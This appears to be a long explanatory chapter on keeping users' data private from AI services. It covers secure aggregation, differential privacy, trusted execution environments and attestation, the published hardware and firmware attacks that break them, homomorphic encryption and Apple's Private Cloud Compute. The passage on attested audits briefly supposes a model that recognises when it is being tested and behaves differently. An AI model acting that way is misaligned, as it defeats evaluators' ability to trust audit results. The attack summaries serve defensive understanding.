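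Apple abandoned the plan in 2022. Sarah Gardner, head of the child-safety group Heat Initiative, urged the company to revive it, arguing that detection would remove millions of images and respect the privacy of the children in them. Apple (2023) replied that it had found no practical way to do this without endangering its users' security. It also asked how users could know that nobody had reconfigured the tool to look for political or religious activity.

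Apple kept a different feature, which warns a child when it detects nudity in a picture the child receives or tries to send. The phone does the check, and Apple does not receive the picture. This feature is compatible with a block on outgoing data, whereas the 2021 plan depended on reporting matches to Apple.

But software can restrict people without reporting on them. In September 2026 Britain announced a law to make it "impossible" for anyone under 18 to take, view or send nude images on a device. The UK government's *UK to have world's strongest online child safety laws* (2026) sets out the principle that nudity filters should be on by default until an adult proves their age. *UK will force Apple and Google to block nude images for kids* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that child-safety groups support the plan, while privacy experts fear it will lead to scanning. Such a filter has to classify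 pictures by their content and will sometimes be wrong, so it can make nude images harder, but not impossible, to exchange.

Regulators have so far not required phones to search for abuse images. The British regulator Ofcom said on 16 November that it had no power to regulate devices (Martin, 2026, *UK leaves client-side scanning out of new child safety rules*). Ofcom can order a company to look for abuse images in private messages using accredited software, but it has not announced any accredited tool. European Union negotiators have provisionally left end-to-end encrypted messages out of their planned scanning rules, according to *Encryption and the scope of voluntary scanning in the EU's Chat Control* (2026).

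### Learning a total without the individual values

A company whose model runs only on its customers' phones cannot see how well the model works. Secure aggregation, which Google uses for statistics from its Private Compute Core, lets such a company learn a total across many phones without learning any single phone's number.

Suppose the phones of Ana, Ben and Chloe have counted how often their owners accepted a suggested reply today, and the counts are 5, 12 and 8. Each pair of phones agrees on a secret random number between 0 and 99, which one phone adds to its count and the other subtracts. The arithmetic wraps around at 100, like a clock, so 124 becomes 24 and −138 becomes 62.

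| Phone | True count | Random numbers | Sent to the company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 5 | + 37 (shared with Ben) + 82 (shared with Chloe) | 124, which becomes 24 |
| Ben | 12 | − 37 (shared with Ana) + 64 (shared with Chloe) | 39 |
| Chloe | 8 | − 82 (shared with Ana) − 64 (shared with Ben) | −138, which becomes 62 |
| Total | 25 | 0 | 125, which becomes 25 |

The company receives 24, 39 and 62, adds them to get 125, and keeps only the last two digits, 25. Any three counts with that total fit the messages equally well, so the company learns nothing else from them. This works only if the true total is below 100, and real systems use a much larger limit.

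The phones use a Diffie-Hellman key exchange to agree on their random numbers without the company finding out. Each pair of phones computes the same secret from messages that anyone can read. Each phone must also check who sent the messages it receives, or the company could pose as the other phones. A model update contains many numbers, so the phones expand each shared secret into a long list of random ones. The work grows quickly with the number of phones, since 1,000 phones form 499,500 pairs. *DisAgg* (2026) describes a later version in which each phone pairs with only some of the others, which reduces the server's work for *N* phones from the order of *N*² to *N* log *N*.

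Phones also lose their connection. If Chloe's message never arrives, Ana's and Ben's messages add up to 63, because the numbers they shared with Chloe no longer cancel. Every phone therefore splits its secrets into pieces beforehand and distributes the pieces among the others. If enough phones remain, they can help the company reconstruct Chloe's two numbers, 82 and 64, which add up to 46 after wrapping around. Subtracting 46 from 63 gives 17, the right total for Ana and Ben.

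This repair would expose Chloe if her message was only late. The company would receive 62, add back 46 and get her true count, 8. *Practical Secure Aggregation for Federated Learning on User-Held Data* (2016) solves the problem by having each phone add another random number that it shares with nobody. If Chloe's were 51, the company would receive 13, and adding back 46 would give it 59 instead of 8. For any one phone, the other phones will help remove either the shared numbers or the private one, but never both.

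The total can reveal individual counts. If it is zero, everyone's count is zero. Ben and Chloe can together subtract their counts from 25 to find Ana's. A company that secretly ran all the phones but one could find the remaining phone's count in the same way. Anyone who saw one total with Chloe and another without her could find her count, if the counts had not changed. Large groups reduce the risk, and Marchiori and colleagues give thousands of devices as an example.

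*Secure Aggregation Is Not All You Need* (2022) describes noise as a further defence. Each phone can add a little random noise to its count before masking it, so that the company sees only a noisy total. The standard measure of this protection is the number ε from differential privacy. One person's data may change the probability of any published result by a factor of at most e^ε. A common method draws the noise from a Laplace distribution, which has a sharply peaked bell shape. The distribution's scale is the most that one person can change the total, divided by ε.

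If the phones cap every count at 20 and ε is 1, the noise has a scale of 20 and a standard deviation of about 28, which is larger than the total of 25 from three phones. With 10,000 phones and an average count of 8, the total is 80,000, and the same noise amounts to an error of about 0.035 per cent. The protection weakens with each further total about the same people, because the ε values add up. After 30 daily totals, ε could reach 30, which is too loose a bound to protect anyone.

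### What current devices can do by themselves

Apple, for example, divides its five 2026 models between the user's device and servers. The two on-device models handle everyday tasks, dictation and requests that combine text with other media, according to iGeeksBlog's *Apple foundation models explained*. The three server models handle general cloud requests, image generation and advanced reasoning. *Large-Model AI for Apple Devices* notes that the more capable on-device model runs only on some of Apple's products. Apple runs its strongest server model on Nvidia's processors instead of its own.

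The best measurements of what local models can do come from *Intelligence per Watt* (Saad-Falcon, Narayan and colleagues, 2025), which tested models that use at most 20 billion parameters at a time on about a million questions. Roughly half the questions were real ChatGPT prompts, and most of the rest were reasoning problems. Qwen3-4B, small enough for a phone, succeeded on 49.6 per cent on average across four sets of questions. The best single model, GPT-OSS-120B, reached 71.4 per cent but needs far more memory than any phone has.

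The study's headline figure is higher, at 88.7 per cent. It counts a question as answered if any of the local models got it right, which assumes a perfect method of choosing among them. For the chat prompts, an answer counted as a success if another model judged it at least as good as one from a much larger model. The main results cover only single questions, not long conversations or tasks with many steps.

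Saad-Falcon and colleagues found that the share of questions local models could handle rose from 23.2 per cent in 2023 to 71.3 per cent in 2025. The newest models in the study date from October 2025. A phone's model may well explain a routine hospital letter correctly today. For a rare diagnosis, the patient might reasonably prefer a stronger model on a server, since a wrong explanation could do more harm than a leak. Some requests, such as booking an appointment with a specialist, have to leave the phone however good its model is.

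The patient should at least know when the system calls on an outside tool or contacts a server. Chung and Badhe audited the public documentation of Apple's on-device toolkit, Apple's private cloud, Gemini Nano and Recall. They could not establish for any of the four that users receive proper notice whenever this happens.

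## Isolated processors and remote attestation

If the patient prefers the stronger model, the hospital letter has to go to someone else's computers in a data centre. Encryption can protect the letter in transit and on disk, but a model cannot explain encrypted text, so at some point the letter must be readable inside a machine that the patient does not control. On an ordinary server, the operator can read it then too. A trusted execution environment is meant to prevent this by using an area of a processor whose memory the hardware encrypts and closes to the machine's operator.

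### How a processor keeps out its operator

Cloud companies usually divide a server into virtual machines, each of which behaves like a separate computer. A program called the hypervisor creates them and allocates memory to them. On an ordinary server, anyone who controls the hypervisor can read and change everything in a customer's virtual machine.

Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP, the two main designs for servers, take that power away. The processor has a separate key for each protected virtual machine and never exposes it to the hypervisor. Circuits inside the processor encrypt data on its way to the memory chips and decrypt it on its way back. An administrator who copies the memory that contains the letter gets only ciphertext.

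Encryption alone does not stop an administrator from overwriting memory or moving it around, which could make the protected software misbehave. AMD's processors therefore keep a table of which virtual machine owns each page of memory and what it may do with that page. On Intel's processors, a small trusted program called the TDX module controls the equivalent records. Intel's older design, SGX, protects part of a single program instead of a whole virtual machine.

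The protection covers only the processor and the encrypted memory, so the software inside must encrypt whatever it sends to a disk or a network. The operator can still switch the machine off and observe some of its activity from outside. Researchers from the University of California San Diego, the German institute CISPA and Google reported that a malicious host could infer sensitive data from how a protected machine uses memory. According to Intel's response, *TDXRay* (2026), programmers can prevent this by following the company's guidance on writing the software inside.

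### The extension to graphics processors

Large language models run mostly on graphics processors, which ordinarily leave their memory open to the host. NVIDIA added a confidential mode with its H100 generation, and *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (Gu, Valdez and colleagues, 2026) describes how it works. The graphics processor cannot provide the protection by itself, so a protected virtual machine on an Intel or AMD processor controls it. The two agree on secret keys at start-up. The virtual machine then encrypts the data and puts it in a shared buffer, where the operator can see only ciphertext. The graphics processor decrypts the data inside its own memory.

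That memory holds the letter in readable form. *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified*, an earlier paper by the same group (Gu, Stephen and colleagues, 2025), explains that NVIDIA protects the memory with a firewall instead of encryption. The memory chips sit in the same sealed package as the processor, and NVIDIA assumes in its threat model that opening the package to tap the wires is impractical. The graphics processor has to erase its memory and keys before another customer gets it.

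Measurements of the slowdown vary widely. *Confidential LLM Inference* (Chrapek, Copik and Mettaz, 2025) found small losses on the H100. *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (Wang, Waqas and Smith, 2026) found larger ones with two models on a rented Google machine. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) tested the newer B200. The table gives output in tokens, the words or parts of words that a model produces.

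| Study | Hardware and task | Cost of the confidential mode |
|---|---|---|
| Chrapek and colleagues | H100, answering | 4 to 8 per cent less output, and smaller losses with larger batches |
| Wang and colleagues | One H100, answering | 15 to 17 per cent fewer tokens per second; 22 to 28 per cent longer wait for the first token |
| Asad and Grunseid | B200, answering, well configured | 1 to 3 per cent less output |
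| Asad and Grunseid | B200, answering, unadapted software | 30 to 40 per cent less output |
| Asad and Grunseid | Eight B200s, training | 10 to 13 per cent slower |

Asad and Grunseid traced the slowdown to communication, since the calculations themselves ran as fast as before. Sending one instruction to the graphics processor took 15.7 microseconds instead of 3.45, because the instruction travels through an encrypted channel. In a test where each step needed about 181 such instructions, the confidential mode took 2.41 times as long. When the program prepared the whole step in advance and sent it as one instruction, it took only 1.04 times as long. Training slows down more because the eight processors constantly exchange encrypted results. Asad and Grunseid work at Confidential.ai, and their study assumed that the system was secure.

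This slowdown is part of the cost C in the rule for choosing between a promise and a barrier. A service that spends $10 million a year on graphics processors would need to spend about $300,000 more to make up for a 3 per cent loss of output. It would need to spend about $2.1 million more to make up for the 17 per cent loss that Wang and colleagues measured for the larger of their two models.

### Attestation step by step

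The patient's phone has no direct way to identify the processor at the other end of the connection, and an operator could falsely claim to have the right one. Attestation replaces that claim with a signed report. The details differ between processor makers, but the exchange has six steps.

1. As the virtual machine loads, the processor computes a hash of its software, a short fingerprint that changes if anything in the software changes. An operator who adds a line that copies letters to a disk therefore cannot keep the old fingerprint.
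2. The phone sends a random number that it has never used before, and the report must contain it. This stops the operator from replaying a report from last month, before somebody replaced the software.
3. The protected software creates a pair of keys, one public and one private. The chip signs the hash, the random number and the public key together. The operator does not have the chip's signing key, so it can neither write a report of its own nor put a different public key into a genuine one.
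4. The phone follows a chain of certificates from the chip's signing key to the chipmaker, and checks that the maker has not revoked any of them. This rejects a program that imitates a chip, and a chip whose key the maker knows to be stolen.
5. The phone compares the hash, and the version numbers of the chip's own firmware, with a list of approved values. A genuine chip also signs reports about hostile or outdated software, and this comparison rejects them.
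6. Only then does the phone release the key that decrypts the letter, locked with the public key from the report. If an earlier check fails, the operator has received nothing it can read.

If H(software) is the hash, r the random number and K the public key, the signature in the third step is

**s = Sign(H(software) ‖ r ‖ K)**

where ‖ means that the values are joined end to end. Leaving out any of the three would reopen an attack. Without r the report could be old, and without K it could be genuine but belong to a different connection.

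The virtual machine checks the graphics processor in a similar way before sending it any data. Gu and colleagues describe a chain of five certificates that ends at NVIDIA, an online check for revoked certificates, and 64 records that the virtual machine compares with values NVIDIA publishes. The phone can rely on the virtual machine for this check because the phone has already approved the hash of the software that performs it. *EnclaveX* (2026), a system that attests both processors, slowed the model's answers no more than the confidential mode alone did.

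Tying an attestation report to the right connection has proved difficult. Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden led research into attested TLS, which combines attestation with the encryption that web browsers use. SC Media's *Confidential computing's remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) reports that the researchers tested seven ways of combining the two, and that none prevented an attack in which the client checks a legitimate server but encrypts its data to a compromised one. The affected systems included Meta's Private Processing for WhatsApp.

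The client must also trust the chipmaker. *Formal Verification of Secure Encrypted Virtualization* (2026) contrasts Intel's more centralized design with AMD's, in which a security processor signs with the individual chip's own key. In both designs, the client accepts a signature because the maker has certified the key. A maker that certified a key held outside a protected chip, willingly or under a secret order, could make an ordinary server look like a protected one.

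### Who checks the approved software

A valid report identifies the software but does not show that it is harmless. If the approved program copied every letter into a diagnostic log and sent the log to the company, all six steps would still succeed. The hash also describes the software only as it was when it loaded, so an intruder who exploits a bug an hour later may take control without changing the hash.

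A hash of the model's weights can show which model answered, but not whether it explains diagnoses correctly or follows an instruction hidden in the letter. Attestation can therefore support a guarantee about what the machine cannot do, but the patient still depends on how the model is disposed to behave.

Somebody has to read the program behind the approved hash. Programmers write source code, which people can read, and a compiler turns it into the machine code that the processor measures. If the company publishes only the source code, a reader cannot tell whether the running program came from it. For a reproducible build, the company fixes the compiler version, the settings and anything else that might vary, such as dates embedded in the files, so that anyone who compiles the source gets the same bytes. A reviewer can then compute the expected hash independently. *AMD SEV-SNP* (2026), an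 introduction to AMD's system, refers to an open-source tool for calculating the measurement that a virtual machine should produce.

The company could still show reviewers a clean program and approve a second one for a few selected patients. A transparency log, which is a public, append-only record of approved software, makes this harder because the phone refuses any program whose hash is not in the log. The company could still add a malicious version, but anyone could find the entry. Apple uses such a log for its private AI cloud.

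The phone can check that a program is in the log without downloading the whole log. The log's operator hashes the entries in pairs, then hashes the results in pairs, and continues until a single value, called the root, remains. The operator then sends the phone the hashes it needs to recompute the path from the program's entry to the root. The number of hashes grows with the logarithm of the number of entries, so the proof for a log with a million entries needs only 20 hashes, or 640 bytes at 32 bytes each.

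The log's operator could also cheat by showing the patient one version of the log and everyone else another. Independent organizations can prevent this by signing each new root after checking that it extends the previous one without altering old entries. The phone then accepts a root only if enough of them have signed it. The log makes an unwanted program discoverable, but a harmful one can still go unnoticed if nobody examines the new entries. Examining them takes much more skill and time if the company publishes machine code without the source.

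### Attesting that a model passed an audit

Attestation can also link a model to its test results. An outside auditor may want to keep its test questions secret, because a developer who knows them could train the model on the answers. The developer does not want to hand over the weights. *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) proposes putting the model and the questions inside a trusted execution environment, which runs the test and signs a statement linking the score to hashes of the model, the questions and the testing program.

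A company could later attest that its service runs the model with the same hash. Suppose a regulator requires a medical assistant to pass a test on refusing to disclose other patients' records. A hospital could check that the assistant it uses is the one that passed, not a cheaper or later version. Further training changes the weights and therefore the hash, so the old test result would no longer apply.

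The statement has to cover the model's instructions, tools and settings as well as the hash of its weights, because the same model can behave differently when these change. The test is also only a sample. By the calculation used earlier for the million letters, a model that passes 1,000 independent tests without a failure may still fail about three times in 1,000 similar requests. It may fail more often on requests unlike the test questions, or outside the test if it can recognize when it is being tested. An attested audit prevents the developer from inventing the score or swapping the model, but the quality of the evidence about the model's disposition still depends on the audit.

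This kind of audit also demands a lot of the hardware, because the developer may own the machine that signs the result and may gain a great deal from a false result.

### Cheap attacks on encrypted memory

In autumn 2025, two groups of researchers published three attacks showing that people with physical access to a server could defeat its memory encryption with inexpensive equipment. Each attack used an interposer, a small circuit board placed between the processor and a memory module.

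The attacks exploit a tradeoff between security and memory size. According to *TEE.fail*, by Chuang, Seto and colleagues, Intel's earlier version of SGX for personal computers had stronger encryption but supported only 512 megabytes of protected memory. To protect up to a terabyte on servers, Intel chose encryption that always produces the same ciphertext for the same data at the same memory address. An observer can therefore recognize repeated values without decrypting them. The server designs also dropped protection against replay, so the processor cannot tell whether an encrypted value is the latest one.

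| Attack | What the researchers broke | Equipment cost | Access needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battering RAM (2025) | Protected memory under Intel SGX and AMD SEV, on servers with older DDR4 memory | Under €50 | Limited access to the server's motherboard |
| WireTap (2025) | The secret key that signs SGX attestation reports, on DDR4 servers | About $1,000 | Physical access, or tampering before delivery |
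| TEE.fail (2025) | Attestation keys for Intel SGX and TDX, and secret keys inside an AMD SEV-SNP machine, on current DDR5 servers | Under $1,000 | Physical access and control of the operating system |
| DDRop (2026) | The integrity of protected machines under TDX, SGX and SEV-SNP on DDR5 servers, including forged TDX reports | $159 in parts | One brief visit and control of the host's software |

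Researchers at KU Leuven built Battering RAM with colleagues in Birmingham, and the university warned that maintenance staff or a government surveillance programme could use such a device without leaving a trace. WireTap did more lasting damage because it extracted the attestation key. Its discoverers told The Hacker News (2025) that someone with that key can pose as genuine SGX hardware while running the code without SGX's protection.

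TEE.fail, from the same team as WireTap, extended this to the newer servers that AI services use. Chuang and colleagues took keys from Intel machines that Intel's own checks rated fully trusted and up to date, which let them sign false reports on any processor. They used second-hand equipment, tweezers and simple soldering irons, whereas earlier work had put the cost of tapping server memory at about $170,000.

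The attack affected NVIDIA's confidential mode indirectly. That mode depends on the protected virtual machine that controls the graphics processor, and the researchers could now forge the report about that machine. They presented an NVIDIA attestation from a different computer as their own and ran AI workloads without protection, and the checks still passed. The NVIDIA attestation was genuine, but nothing reliable linked it to the computer receiving the user's data.

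Software updates cannot repair the underlying weakness. Chuang and colleagues report that Intel told them an update could not change the memory encryption of existing processors. De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues (2026), in *DDRop*, later exploited the missing protection against stale data. They compare encrypted memory to a locked notebook without dates or page numbers, in which nobody can tell that the newest line is missing. Their device let a virtual machine containing a backdoor pass attestation as a trusted one. The Hacker News' *New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing* (2026) notes that DDRop is the first interposer attack to break the integrity of an up-to-date TDX system, whereas earlier ones could only read data.

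### Whether physical attacks are out of scope

The chipmakers replied that they had never promised to stop such attacks. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) says the research did not change Intel's position that physical attacks of this type are out of scope. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) gives the same reason for planning no mitigations. After WireTap, Intel recommended running servers in physically secure places and choosing cloud providers with independent physical security.

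This is a reasonable answer for a hospital that trusts its cloud provider's guards and worries about intruders or a dishonest administrator working remotely, but a poor one when the operator is the party to be kept out, because the operator decides who enters the building. Schneier (2025), in a short commentary titled *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves*, objected that physical access is "exactly the threat model secure enclaves are supposed to secure against". Intel and AMD published their exclusion of physical attacks, so his objection applies better to services that advertise protection from the cloud provider without mentioning that exclusion.

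The threat model for the hospital letter excluded a person who takes the processor apart in a laboratory, but none of these attacks requires that. De Meulemeester and colleagues say their board can be installed in minutes, whether by technicians or contractors, through tampering during delivery, or through access compelled by a government. Anyone who offers a guarantee that covers only remote access should state that limit, because a reader could otherwise take "even the operator cannot read it" to include the operator's own technicians.

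The parts of the combined system also assume different attackers. In the threat model that Gu and colleagues describe for NVIDIA's confidential mode, an attacker may have physical access to the host and may tap the connection between the two processors. But the mode relies on Intel's or AMD's attestation, which fails against someone who taps the memory. The weaker threat model therefore limits the guarantee for the whole system.

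Even if the data centre is guarded, an attacker could buy a server, extract its key at home and use the key to impersonate a protected machine elsewhere. The client therefore has to know both that the signing chip is genuine and where it is. Chuang and colleagues describe two responses that some blockchain services have begun to adopt. One is to verify that the hardware is in a secure cloud facility, and the other is to accept only processors on a list of those known to be in a safe place. Both exclude the server at home, but they require the client to trust the cloud company's staff again.

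The protection remains useful to the patient if the company that runs the assistant rents its machines from a separate cloud provider. The company's staff cannot insert a device into the provider's servers, and the provider's technicians may have no reason to want the letters. An attack would require one company to break into the other's property or the two to cooperate. If one company runs both the assistant and the data center, only its own rules and guards keep the assistant's staff away from the servers.

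### Attacks that need no visit

Some attacks found in 2026 need only software and fall within the makers' accepted threat model. They are also more useful to a dishonest operator than physical attacks, because the operator could run them on thousands of servers without opening any.

Three of them concern AMD's SEV-SNP. A technique called Fabricked gave a malicious host full access to a protected machine's memory and let it forge attestation reports, with a 100 per cent success rate, according to Tom's Hardware. *Mior* (2026), by a team at ETH Zurich, describes an attack that used a separate flaw and also let the host read and change protected memory. It worked in all 1,000 attempts, according to The Hacker News' *New Mior and Skyfall Attacks Let Rogue Cloud Hosts Steal Secrets* (2026). In another test, the team made a malicious virtual machine produce reports that described a harmless one.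 The attacker must control the hypervisor and the firmware that starts the server, but AMD's threat model assumes that both may be hostile.

The third, *SKYFALL*, reads data that a protected machine leaves behind inside the processor. Researchers at ETH Zurich and Google used it to recover a disk-encryption key from a test machine. AMD lists fixes for Mior and Skyfall dated 12 August 2026. AMD planned to send server makers the complete firmware for Skyfall in November and for Mior in December. The server makers then have to pass it on to their customers.

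In August 2026, Intel (2026) also issued firmware updates for flaws in the TDX module that it rated high in severity. An earlier security review of version 1.5 of the module, published by Google, found several new vulnerabilities. Manufacturers sometimes protect against attacks they consider out of scope. AMD's *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* announced protection against one that required physical access, and described this protection as an additional layer of defence.

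Attestation should help clients during the weeks when some servers have a fix and others do not. The attestation report includes the firmware version, so a client can refuse a server that has not installed the update. This works only if a server with old firmware cannot claim a newer version, and AMD introduced signing keys tied to the firmware version to prevent that. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) reports a software-only attack that extracted the secret from which those keys are derived on the first generation of SEV-SNP processors. A client relying on the version number would have to reject that generation altogether.

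### A design that outsiders can barely inspect

Saltzer and Schroeder wanted protection mechanisms to be small enough for someone to check line by line. NVIDIA's confidential mode is far from meeting that standard. Gu and colleagues call it "difficult to inspect" because NVIDIA publishes few specifications, keeps most of the relevant software closed and adds the protection to a large existing system. Gu and colleagues had to reconstruct the design from patents, a talk, forum posts and the messages passing between components. NVIDIA's sources were inconsistent about which part of the chip produces the attestation report.

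In their experiments on an H100, the firewall hid almost all of the chip's control registers from the host, but 1,042 fields, 0.02 per cent of those scanned, still returned values, and what most of them do is not publicly documented. The virtual machine encrypted the content of its commands to the graphics processor but left most of the accompanying information readable. A malicious host could follow which operations were under way and might be able to repeat, reorder or drop some of them. The duration of large transfers could also reveal their size.

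These leaks concern commands and timing, not the text of a patient's letter. Because the software is closed, Gu and colleagues could not determine whether the protection was complete for one important route, which carries the ordinary calculations. They reported their findings to NVIDIA. They tested a single H100, not the connections between processors that large models need.

An outsider can therefore confirm that a server contains a genuine NVIDIA chip with approved firmware, but has to trust NVIDIA about much of what that firmware does. A transparency log for the assistant's own software does not remove the need for that trust, because the closed firmware runs beneath that software.

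### Computing on data that stays encrypted

With homomorphic encryption, the patient does not have to trust the server's chip to keep the letter secret. The patient's device encrypts the letter, the server computes on the ciphertext, and the device decrypts the result. The server never has the key, so even an operator who controls all of its hardware and software cannot read the letter.

A toy version of the RSA encryption method shows how this is possible. To encrypt a number, the device cubes it and keeps the remainder after division by 33. The number 2 is encrypted as 8, and 4 is encrypted as 31, the remainder of 64. The server multiplies 8 by 31 to get 248, which leaves a remainder of 17. Encrypting 8, the product of 2 and 4, also gives 17, because 8 cubed is 512, which leaves 17. The server has therefore obtained the encrypted product of two numbers without decrypting them.

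The toy version is insecure and can only multiply. Fully homomorphic methods can both add and multiply, which is enough to build or approximate any calculation. But their ciphertexts are much larger than the original data and contain random noise, which grows with each operation. The server has to refresh them periodically to keep the answer readable, and each refresh takes a lot of computation. Language models also use functions that are neither sums nor products, so the server has to approximate them.

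Schneier calls such techniques expensive and esoteric. In *THOR* (2024), Moon, Yoo and colleagues needed about ten minutes on one graphics processor to run BERT-base, a 2018 language model with about 110 million parameters, on a short encrypted text. A chat model with 8 billion parameters is about 70 times as large and has to run again for each token of its answer. Newer methods and specialized chips may reduce the overhead considerably, but it is still far larger than the few per cent that a trusted execution environment adds.

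Homomorphic encryption hides the letter from the server but, unlike attestation, does not by itself show which program or model the server applied to it, so an operator could substitute a cheaper model without the patient knowing. Proving that the server ran the right one requires further cryptography, which adds more computation. For a simple calculation on very sensitive data, such as adding up test results from several hospitals, the encryption alone may be practical and sufficient. But a patient who wants a large model to explain a letter in conversation must currently trust either a chip or the operator's promise.

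## Cloud assistants whose operators cannot read or keep requests

Apple, Google and Meta each run a cloud service for people in the patient's position, who want help from a large model without letting a company keep their letter. The services combine isolated hardware with attestation, and the companies state that even their own staff cannot read the requests. Apple's service, Private Cloud Compute, came first. Mortensen (2025), in *The Unofficial Guide to Apple’s Private Cloud Compute*, dates its release to October 2024 and considers Meta's approach essentially identical. Mortensen has a commercial interest in the design because his company offers a similar service to customers outside Apple and WhatsApp.

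### One request through Private Cloud Compute

When the patient photographs the letter, the iPhone first checks whether its own model can handle the question. If it can't, the phone prepares a request for the cloud, consisting of the prompt, the model to use and a few settings. Apple's *Private Cloud Compute* describes what happens next.

The phone has to show that it is allowed to use the service without revealing whose phone it is. It does this with a blind signature, in which the signer approves a token without seeing it. In the toy version of RSA that multiplied encrypted numbers, signing a number means finding another number whose cube leaves the first as its remainder after division by 33. With numbers hundreds of digits long, only the holder of a secret key can do that.

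Suppose the phone's token is 5. The phone picks a secret random number, 2, and cubes it to get 8. It multiplies 5 by 8 to get 40, divides that by 33, and sends Apple the remainder, 7. Apple returns 28, because 28 cubed also leaves a remainder of 7 when divided by 33. The phone divides 28 by its secret number to get 14, which is a valid signature on the token because 14 cubed leaves a remainder of 5. Apple sees 7 and 28 when it issues the signature, and 5 and 14 when the phone uses it. Apple cannot link the two pairs, because a different secret number would have turned almost any other token into 7.

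The phone sends its traffic through a relay that another company runs, which hides the phone's internet address from Apple. A load balancer, the program that distributes work among Apple's servers, then offers the phone a small set of servers that are probably free. The phone checks each server's certificate and attestation, and rejects any server whose software is not in Apple's public transparency log. It encrypts the letter, then encrypts the key so that only the remaining servers can recover it. The relay and the load balancer pass the letter on but do not have the key to decrypt it.

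One of the servers decrypts the letter, runs the model, returns an encrypted explanation and then deletes the letter. It also regularly discards the areas of memory that handle requests, in case a program failed to clear something. If a faulty program wrote part of the letter to the disk, that part would be encrypted with a key that the server's security processor generated at random at start-up and never saved. Restarting the server erases the key, which makes the old contents of the disk unreadable. Until then, the fragment could survive on the running machine.

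### Five requirements and what enforces them

Apple built the service around five requirements. Each one rules out a particular kind of abuse.

| Requirement | What enforces it | Abuse it rules out |
|---|---|---|
| Stateless computation: the server uses a request only to answer it and keeps nothing | Deletion after each reply, and a disk key that is lost at every restart | Staff collect old letters to train a new model |
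| Enforceable guarantees: privacy depends only on parts that Apple can technically constrain | Servers that run only signed code, fixed at start-up, and load balancers without keys | An engineer who is fixing a load balancer records thousands of readable requests |
| No privileged runtime access: nobody has a special way in, even in an emergency | Software without remote login or debugging tools | An administrator, or a thief with an administrator's password, reads letters on a live server |
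| Non-targetability: an attacker cannot single out one person | Blind signatures, the outside relay and the small set of servers for each request | An attacker steers one patient's letters to a server under the attacker's control |
| Verifiable transparency: outsiders can check which software handles requests | The public log, and phones that refuse unlisted software | Apple shows researchers one program and secretly runs another |

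The fourth requirement, non-targetability, is unusual because it assumes that some of the other protections will fail, and it limits what an attacker gains when they do. Apple's threat model includes a skilled attacker with physical access to a server, whom Intel and AMD exclude from theirs. To guard against such an attacker, Apple photographs each server's parts in high resolution during manufacture, seals the machine with a tamper switch and inspects it again on arrival, while an outside observer monitors the process.

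Suppose, with invented numbers, that Apple has 1,000 servers and each phone encrypts its request for 10 of them. An attacker who controls one server can decrypt about 1 per cent of all requests. If a patient sends five letters, the chance that the attacker can read at least one is 1 − 0.99⁵, or 4.9 per cent. Without this protection, the attacker could direct all five letters to the compromised server. The protection does less for the population, because the attacker can still read about 1 per cent of all letters.

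### Why a missing tool is better than a forbidden one

Apple removed the remote login program from its servers. Mortensen points out that merely forbidding staff to use it for reading requests would have left the access path in place. The difference matters most during an outage, when administrators of an ordinary cloud service log in with wide powers and work in a hurry. Apple gives the example of an administrator who accidentally copies users' data while trying to rescue data from a failing server. A rule for staff also doesn't stop criminals who steal administrators' passwords to get the same powers.

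Logging has a similar problem. A general-purpose log accepts whatever text a programmer sends to it, so one careless line of code can copy the hospital letter into a file that many people read. Apple left out this kind of log, and its servers can send out only measurements and messages whose structure Apple has specified and reviewed in advance. This follows Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of fail-safe defaults. The reviewers can still approve a field that reveals too much, so users must still trust Apple's staff, though less than they would with a general-purpose log.

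Outsiders can also check that a login program is missing more easily than they can check that administrators obey rules. A researcher can examine the published software and establish that it contains no such program, but nobody outside Apple can watch what its administrators do. Apple can't quietly add the program to a running server, because the server accepts no new code after start-up. Apple would have to sign a new release, list it in the log and restart the machine, which would destroy the key to whatever the old software had left on the disk.

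This slows Apple's repairs, since its engineers lose the tools they would normally use to find a fault. Mortensen adds that anonymous requests make it hard to charge customers for what they use.

### The extension to Google's data centres

In June 2026 Apple announced that Private Cloud Compute would also run on Google's servers. Apple had worked with Google on its newest models, which build on the technology behind Google's Gemini. It wanted the extra capacity for the most demanding tasks, such as complex reasoning and using software tools. Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* lists the hardware as Intel processors with TDX, NVIDIA graphics processors in confidential mode, and Google's Titan security chip.

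Researchers had broken the attestation of the first two with cheap equipment less than a year before, and several of Apple's additions make such attacks harder to use. One is an append-only ledger of every Google machine in the service. If a criminal extracted the signing key from a second-hand server, that server would not be in the ledger.

Apple also requires at least two roots of trust, from independent vendors, for any component that could leak user data if compromised. A root of trust is the hardware where the chain of signatures starts. If an attacker had a 2 per cent chance of breaking each root in a given year, and the chances were independent, the chance of breaking both would be 0.04 per cent. The chances might not be independent if the attacker were Google. Apple does not specify which vendors it pairs, but if they are Intel and Google, Google designed one of the chips and controls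 the building that contains the other.

Apple uses an isolated virtual machine, but it also counts all the software on the server as part of the trusted base, including the layer underneath that confidential computing normally treats as hostile. Patil and Lagar-Cavilla (2026) report in *Powering the next era of Confidential AI* that Apple and Google built an open-source version of this layer so that outsiders could inspect it. The keys that open requests are in a separate virtual machine that receives no input from outside.

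The arrangement also divides power between two companies. Google houses the machines, but Apple's devices accept only machines running software that Apple has approved. Google's technicians cannot install a program that copies letters without defeating the attestation, and Apple's staff cannot enter Google's building to tamper with the hardware. For the patient, this may be safer in one respect than a service that one company both programs and houses.

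It is harder to establish how much of this protection is working. Apple wrote in June that the service would phase in the full set of protections during a summer preview, but did not list which were active from the start. NVIDIA states that its processors are already in use for the service. In July, InfoQ (2026) reported that the preview was still expanding, that Apple was still running its own servers alongside Google's, and that the updated security guide would follow later in the year. A patient who used the service that summer therefore had to trust Apple about which safeguards were active.

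### What outsiders have examined in Apple's system

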